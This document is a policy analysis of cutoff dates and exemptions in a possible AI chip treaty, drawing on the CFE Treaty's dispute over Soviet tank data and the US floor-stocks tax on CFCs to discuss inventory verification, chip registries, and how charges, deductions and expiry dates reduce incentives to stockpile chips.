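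But inspectors who sample a list can't find chips that were left off it. To find those, they have to start from sales records or electricity use, or search for hidden sites. Tom's Hardware reports that smugglers have removed chips from servers after an inspection, so inspectors also have to make sure that the chips they counted stay in place. Scher and Thiergart therefore want cameras and controls at the exits of data centres if routine visits aren't frequent enough.

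A treaty that restricts chips but lets owners replace failed ones gives them a reason to report false failures. A company could declare 100,000 chips on the baseline date, report a year later that 20,000 have failed, and hide those 20,000 while it buys replacements. To prevent this, the treaty should let owners replace a chip only after they hand over the broken one. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips to certify their destruction.

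### The dispute over Soviet tanks

The most important test of a declared inventory is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed on 19 November 1990. It let each alliance keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured vehicles between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and it also limited aircraft and helicopters. Countries had 40 months after the treaty took effect to destroy or convert the excess. The excess was calculated from what they declared at signature, so each tank missing from the Soviet list reduced the number the Soviet Union had to destroy or convert.

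The day before the signing, delegates exchanged books of data in Vienna's Hofburg Palace, according to a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists' website. The Soviet figures surprised them. The Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the treaty area in July 1988 but declared only 20,694. *Reduction Years*, a later chapter of the history, reports that the Soviet Union had moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out of the area before signature, which was legal because nobody had signed the treaty yet.

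The Soviet army was leaving Eastern Europe at the time, so it would have moved some of this equipment anyway. But it could have kept the equipment west of the Urals, where the treaty would have counted it. Some observers suspected the Soviet military was trying to get around the limits.

The Soviet Union had also reassigned 933 tanks, 1,080 artillery pieces and 1,725 armoured vehicles to naval infantry and new coastal defence units. It had moved more than 1,700 other armoured vehicles to the forces that ran its nuclear missiles. All this equipment was still inside the treaty area, but Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty didn't cover these forces.

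These changes reduced the number of Soviet sites open to routine inspection from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. According to a US Senate committee's report on the treaty, each country had to accept inspections in proportion to the number of sites it declared, so by declaring fewer sites, the Soviet Union also reduced how often others could inspect it. A chip treaty can avoid this by basing the number of inspections in each country on the number of chips that makers have sold to it.

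#### How other countries challenged the data

The treaty gave countries 90 days to correct their figures. The United States, Britain, Germany and Canada questioned the Soviet data in the treaty's consultative group, which met almost continuously that winter. There were two separate disputes.

One dispute was about the count. American officials told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet figures were wrong by 20,000 to 40,000 items. In January 1991, US intelligence cut that estimate to between 2,000 and 3,000, according to the ratification chapter on the Federation of American Scientists website. Five weeks before the signing, the Soviet foreign minister had sent Washington figures on the transfers out of the treaty area, and they matched the declaration. So in this case the checkers' first estimate was much further off than the declaration. The Senate committee's report suggests this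 was partly because the treaty covered anything still in the area at signature, and it was hard to tell from American satellite images when particular items had left.

The other dispute was about the reassigned units, and better intelligence couldn't settle it because everyone agreed on the numbers. In December the Soviet defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, refused to count their equipment, and the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told him the United States would accept that "over my dead body". On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted revised data that still excluded the units. The same day, Secretary of State James Baker announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

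Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also used the 90-day correction period to sharply increase the amount of equipment they planned to export, to about 5,560 and 1,326 items respectively. The treaty didn't count equipment awaiting export, so this would have lowered the number of items they had to destroy. A chip treaty should let parties correct mistakes during the correction period but not change what they plan to do with their chips.

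#### The settlement

In June 1991, seven months after the signing, the Soviet Union made two pledges:

- **Reassigned equipment.** The naval and coastal units could keep their equipment, but it would count toward the Soviet limits, so the Soviet Union had to make equivalent cuts elsewhere. It would also cap the missile forces' vehicles without counting them. This pledge was legally binding.
- **Equipment east of the Urals.** The Soviet Union would destroy or convert 14,500 items by the end of 1995, in a way that satellites could see. This pledge was only politically binding.

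Bush sent the treaty to the Senate in July, and it entered into force a year later. Russia, which had taken over the pledge about equipment east of the Urals, announced six weeks before the deadline that it couldn't afford to finish in time. The other countries eventually accepted a new deadline of 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' online history.

Moving equipment before the signing worked fairly well for the Soviet Union. Its pledge to destroy equipment covered only about a quarter of what it had moved, and other countries couldn't inspect the destruction on site. Equipment still in the area at signing was treated much more strictly.

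A company could ship its chips to a country that hasn't joined the treaty, or a government could transfer them to its army and claim that the treaty doesn't cover military computers. The clause should therefore count every chip that a party or its companies controlled on the chosen date, wherever it is and whichever organisation runs it. It should also require a list of chips that left the country in the year before that date. A seven-month dispute starting in January 2027 would be damaging, because by the earlier projection almost 40 million more H100-equivalents would arrive before it ended.

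Some errors in the data were probably honest. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states declared 1,789 fewer tanks for destruction than it had been required to destroy. *Reduction Years* attributes this partly to war and confused records, since in parts of the Caucasus nobody claimed the tanks that Russian troops had left behind. Chips could also be left without an owner if a data-centre company goes bankrupt, so the treaty should make the building's operator responsible for any chips that no one claims.

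### How small a site inspectors can find

Understated inventories are a serious risk only if owners can hide chips. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues judge that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about a site with 1,000 and think fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at what is visible from outside. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling.

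| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | High |
| 10,000 | About 1 day | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Uncertain |
| 100 | 4 months | Low |

The evidence for a boundary near 10,000 chips is thin and comes mainly from one program that classifies satellite images. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these findings assume nobody is trying to hide the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

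The number of buildings to search also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Sales records cover much more of the stock than searches for buildings do. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million H100-equivalents and could trace 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. It had identified the buildings for only 15 percent, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of all but roughly a million. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres.

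Public documents about buildings can mislead too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with company announcements and permits, and found that the images didn't always match the documents.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or about 450 chips at $30,000 each. Epoch AI's middle estimate of all smuggling to China is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Trade data can expose individual smugglers, but at this rate it finds too few chips to correct a national total.

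An inventory with these gaps can be good enough to calculate a baseline and still fail to show that nobody has a secret training site. A million missing H100-equivalents would be about 5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That gap is tolerable when negotiators are dividing up allowances, unless most of the missing chips belong to one country. But if someone connected those chips into one hidden cluster, it could perform 10^24 operations in about 17 minutes.

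### Registering chips before a treaty exists

Records get harder to reconstruct as chips change hands and companies close, so governments could start a register now and choose a baseline from it later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a registry that tracks each chip from manufacture to destruction as feasible in the near term, and compares it to how inspectors account for nuclear material. Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that factories report what they make to an international body, whose inspectors would compare the reports with production logs, customs papers and purchase records.

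No such international registry exists. The closest American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which was still a bill in November 2026. It would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, though they never put this in writing. A basic register needs only serial numbers and addresses, not chips that report their own location.

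A register is also more accurate if it starts before treaty talks. Owners don't yet know whether declared chips will later earn an allowance or bring restrictions, so they can't tell whether to overstate or understate their holdings. The figures become less reliable once owners can guess.

However, a register may persuade buyers that a limit is coming. The buyer's rule shows how this could start a rush. The table uses the dollar figures from the secret-date example ($60,000 gained by qualifying, $15,000 lost by failing to qualify) and illustrative probabilities.

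| | Chance of a limit | Chance that a late chip qualifies | Expected gain before the $6,000 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No register | 15 percent | 80 percent | $6,750 |
| Register with no baseline date | 25 percent | 80 percent | $11,250 |
| Register with a credible past baseline | 25 percent | 40 percent | $3,750 |

Without a register, buyers gain little by buying chips early. A register makes buying early much more attractive if it makes a limit seem more likely but leaves the exemption's baseline undecided. If governments also announce that any future exemption will use a cutoff date that has already passed, and buyers mostly believe them, buying early is no longer worthwhile. The register's records help make that promise believable, because governments can't later claim they have no choice but to exempt recent chips.

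Governments can also make the register a weaker sign that a treaty is coming. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling, which buyers already know the United States wants to do, so they would infer little about a treaty if it passed. If governments record the inventory every three months, buyers also have no single date to aim for.

China and the United States may not want to show each other where all their data centres are before they have a treaty. Each could keep its inventory secret and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the inventory that changes if anyone alters a single entry. If they later sign one, each would hand over its inventory, and the other would recalculate the code to check that nothing had been changed. The code doesn't prove that the inventory was accurate, so inspectors would still have to compare its entries with sales and electricity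 records from the same date.

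## Reducing what exempt chips are worth

A cutoff date or baseline decides which chips qualify for an exemption. Drafters can also make the exemption less valuable, so buyers gain less by rushing to buy chips before the cutoff. The United States did something similar in the 1990s, when it taxed CFCs that companies already had in stock.

### The American tax on stored CFCs

From 1 January 1990, manufacturers and importers paid a tax of $1.37 on each pound of CFCs they sold or used. That was about twice the price of the product, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American nonprofit. The rate rose to $1.67 in 1992, $3.35 in 1993, $4.35 in 1994 and $5.35 in 1995. After that it rose by 45 cents a year, which works out to $19.30 a pound for 2026. A 2026 filing by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, still describes the tax as in force (*Supporting Statement*).

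A tax on sales alone would have let companies avoid a rate increase by stocking up in December, just before it took effect. Congress added a floor-stocks tax to prevent this, as the IRS economist Sara Boroshok explains in *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*. A floor-stocks tax applies to goods already held in stock on the day a new or higher tax starts. Each time the rate rose, distributors and other holders paid the difference between the new rate and the tax already paid on their gas. For a pound of the car refrigerant CFC-12, this was 30 cents in 1992 and $1.68 in 1993.

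A later article by Boroshok, *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, gives the results. The 1993 stock is worked back from the growth it reports.

| | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor-stocks tax on a pound of CFC-12 | $1.68 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Businesses that paid it | 1,032 | 939 | 980 |
| Revenue | $47.8 million | $53.4 million | $55.8 million |
| Taxed stock on 1 January (pounds) | 43 million | 58.1 million | 62.3 million |

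Companies kept hoarding despite the tax. The taxed stock equalled about six weeks of sales by manufacturers and importers in 1993, and about five and a half months of their much smaller sales in 1995. Boroshok attributes the growth to the coming ban on production. Stocks might have grown faster without the tax, but there was no untaxed group to compare them with. Growth slowed from 35 percent in 1993 to 7 percent in 1994, probably because of something other than the tax, such as shrinking production, since holders faced the same $1 charge at the end of both years.

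The tax was small compared with what a hoarder could gain. A distributor who bought a pound of CFC-12 in late 1992 and kept it until January 1996 paid

1.68 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.45 = $4.13

in floor-stocks tax. After production ended, CFCs sold for $28 to $40 a pound at retail. A distributor would have received less than that, but probably still far more than the tax. The tax cancelled the benefit of buying before a tax increase, but it left most of the benefit of owning something that companies could no longer make. The floor-stocks rate even went down in 1996, the year the ban began, as the IRS's *Form 6627* (1996) shows.

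Hoerner judged that the tax as a whole helped cut production well beyond what the Montreal Protocol required. Boroshok describes another view, that the production limits would have raised prices anyway, so the tax mainly captured profits that producers would have made from the shortage. Capturing such profits would be useful in a chip treaty, because buyers would be rushing to earn them.

Some of the tax's exemptions would be serious loopholes if applied to chips. Under the regulation (Tax Notes, *Sec. 52.4682-4 Floor stocks tax*), a grocery chain that stored CFCs for its own refrigerators paid nothing. With the same exemption for chips, Meta would pay nothing, because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders (Rajgopal 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Gas sealed inside a finished refrigerator was also exempt, so a chip mounted in a server might escape the charge. Holders with less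 than 400 pounds of the main gases usually paid nothing, and each subsidiary with its own tax number counted separately. Under a similar rule, a company could avoid a chip charge by dividing its chips among subsidiaries.

The tax fell on whoever legally owned the gas at the first moment of 1 January, even if it was still on its way to them. This rule is worth copying because a similar charge on chips would cover those in transit.

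### Four measures for chips

Drafters could combine any of these:

- **A charge** on each chip acquired after a reference date, which can be earlier than the cutoff. Owners of older chips pay nothing.
- **An allowance deduction**, which counts exempt chips toward the total a party may hold. If the total is 100 chips and 20 are exempt, the party may have only 80 others.
- **A replacement ban**, which stops owners from replacing exempt chips that fail or wear out.
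- **An expiry date**, after which exempt chips may do only the work that the treaty allows on other chips.

The replacement ban and the expiry date depend on how long chips last.

### How long exempt chips would last

Cloud companies have run chips for longer than the few years that Scher and colleagues expect. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia released the chip, and that Microsoft retired the newer V100 after eight years. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100s, which date from 2020, as the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes.

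Few chips break, so a ban on replacing broken ones may do little to shrink the exempt stock. Zeoli cites a research cluster called Delta, where operators physically replaced 0.36 percent of A100s and 0.82 percent of H100s a year. At the H100 rate, the ban would remove only about 6 percent of the stock in eight years. However, the Delta rates come from only six replaced cards, and older chips may fail more often.

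Chips lose value much faster than they break. By March 2026, a used V100 cost $60, 99.4 percent less than at launch, and a used A100 cost $1,900, down 84 percent, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026). Epoch AI found that recent chip designs last appeared in the largest training runs a median of 3.9 years after release. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years.

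*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that companies usually spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years in their accounts, and that some investors think this is too long. The investor Michael Burry estimates that large technology companies will understate these costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doesn't find the companies' estimates unreasonable.

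A ban on new chips would slow the fall in old chips' value, and a shortage can reverse it. Zeoli reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026.

The table shows how quickly the 53 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 would stop running if each chip lasted four or eight years and owners couldn't replace it. It assumes that chips delivered in 2026 run until the end of 2030 or 2034, and counts all chips from before 2024 as 2023 deliveries.

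| End of year | Four-year life (millions left) | Eight-year life (millions left) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 |
| 2028 | 46 | 53 |
| 2029 | 33 | 53 |
| 2030 | 0 | 53 |
| 2032 | 0 | 46 |
| 2033 | 0 | 33 |
| 2034 | 0 | 0 |

Real retirements would be more gradual, but the slow start is realistic because most installed chips are new. A rush to build before the cutoff would make the stock even newer.

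### What each measure does to one chip

Zeoli follows the earnings of an H100 that cost $40,000 in the second half of 2023, including its share of the server and network. At market rents, it would have earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it earns $12,000 in each of the next three years, the total is about $101,000, for a profit of about $61,000. Rents were very high in 2023, so this chip is a reasonable stand-in for one bought just before a treaty makes chips scarce.

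Suppose the buyer couldn't get a chip after the cutoff, so the whole $61,000 depends on the exemption. At the 40 percent annual holding cost used earlier, buying six months early costs $8,000. By the buyer's rule, buying early is worthwhile only if the exemption is worth more than $40,000 at a 20 percent chance of a treaty, or more than $8,000 if the treaty is certain.

| Rule for the chip | Buyer's gain | Worth buying early at 20 percent odds? | Worth it if the treaty is certain? |
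|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | $61,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $25,000 charge | $36,000 | No | Yes |
| $55,000 charge | $6,000 | No | No |
| Expiry after four years | $37,000 | No | Yes |
| Expiry after two years | $10,300 | No | Yes |
| $25,000 charge and expiry after four years | $12,000 | No | Yes |
| One chip deducted from the buyer's own allowance | About $0 | No | No |

The deduction cancels the gain from an exempt chip if the treaty still allows some new chips, the buyer would have used its whole allowance, and a chip bought later would have earned the same profit. The exempt chip then replaces an equally good one. But if the allowance belongs to the whole country, a company that expects to get 5 percent of it loses only a twentieth of a chip from its share for each exempt chip it buys, and still gains about $58,000. To prevent this, national law would have to deduct each company's exempt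 chips from that company's own allowance.

Expiry dates reduce the value of exempt chips less than they seem to, because chips earn most of their money early. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that a new data centre typically earns back its cost within a few quarters. Expiry would remove more of the chips' value if a ban on new chips kept earnings steady. With the same $101,000 in earnings spread evenly over six years, a four-year limit would leave a profit of about $27,000, and a two-year limit would cause a loss of about $6,000.

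The table leaves out the replacement ban because the ban wouldn't affect the first chip's earnings. But without the ban, the owner could buy another chip after six years and make the same $61,000 profit again. At 10 percent interest, that second profit would be worth about $34,000 at the time of the first purchase.

The right charge is hard to set in advance, since nobody knows how scarce chips will become. Drafters could link it to rents instead. Suppose an H100 rents for $2.75 an hour on the reference date, about the price in mid-September 2026, and for $5.50 after the treaty starts. If customers rent it for 6,132 hours a year, or 70 percent of the time, its owner earns an extra $16,863. A charge of 90 percent of that increase would collect about $15,200 a year, and it would collect nothing if rents didn't rise. Drafters would need a reliable rent index that large owners couldn't easily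 manipulate.

### Consent, collection and pressure to extend

Owners may refuse to support a treaty that removes much of an exemption's value. A charge should meet the least resistance, because companies that bought before the reference date pay nothing. An expiry date affects every owner. If chips last eight years, a four-year limit would end the exemption for chips from 2026 halfway through their lives. A deduction could stop a country from signing if its exempt chips exceed its allowance, because it could not add any more.

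A charge also needs someone to collect it in every country. The American tax was hard to enforce even with one government in charge. EPA checked companies that had CFC allowances but didn't know that others were importing without them. Customs officers knew who was importing but didn't know the limits existed, according to *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax* (Pasfield and Paeffgen, 2013). Smugglers took advantage of this, and Boroshok cites an estimate that smuggling cost the government about $100 million a year in lost tax, about a fifth of what the tax raised in 1995.

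The charge could be harder to collect on chips than on CFCs. CFCs had to cross the border to reach American users, but a chip in a country without the charge can serve customers anywhere over the internet. Chip makers' sales records would help, because the charge depends on an accurate inventory and there are far fewer makers than owners. In the American case, 190 manufacturers and importers paid an average of about $2 million in 1995, while the 980 holders of stock paid an average of about $57,000.

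A government that wanted more chips could also collect the charge and quietly refund it to its own companies. The treaty could prevent this by directing the money to an international fund, but the government could still subsidize its companies in other ways. An allowance deduction is harder to undo, because no subsidy can restore the allowance a country has lost. It therefore works better to use charges against companies and deductions against governments.

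An expiry date works only if buyers believe it will hold. Owners would lobby to extend it, and they might well succeed, as Russia did when it got more time to destroy its tanks. In the example, if buyers see an even chance that governments will drop the four-year limit, the expected gain from buying early rises from $37,000 to $49,000, and buying early becomes worthwhile again at 20 percent odds. Drafters can make an extension less likely by requiring every party to agree to it. They can also phase the exemption out, for example by ending it for a quarter of each owner's chips every year, so that owners don't take the whole loss at once.

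### If the cutoff date leaks

Suppose officials leak in October that the cutoff will be 31 December. A charge still works if its reference date is 1 October or earlier, because everyone who buys after the leak has to pay. If the reference date is also 31 December, nobody who buys during the rush pays the charge. A deduction works no matter when the date leaks, provided governments have already fixed the allowance and early purchases can't raise it.

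After a leak, an expiry date and a replacement ban still reduce the reward for buying early, but perhaps not by enough. A leaked date usually means governments are close to agreement, so buyers will see the treaty as nearly certain. In the example, drafters would then have to remove at least $53,000 of the $61,000 gain to make buying early pointless. A full deduction from the buyer's own allowance would be enough by itself. A four-year expiry would also need a charge of at least $29,000.
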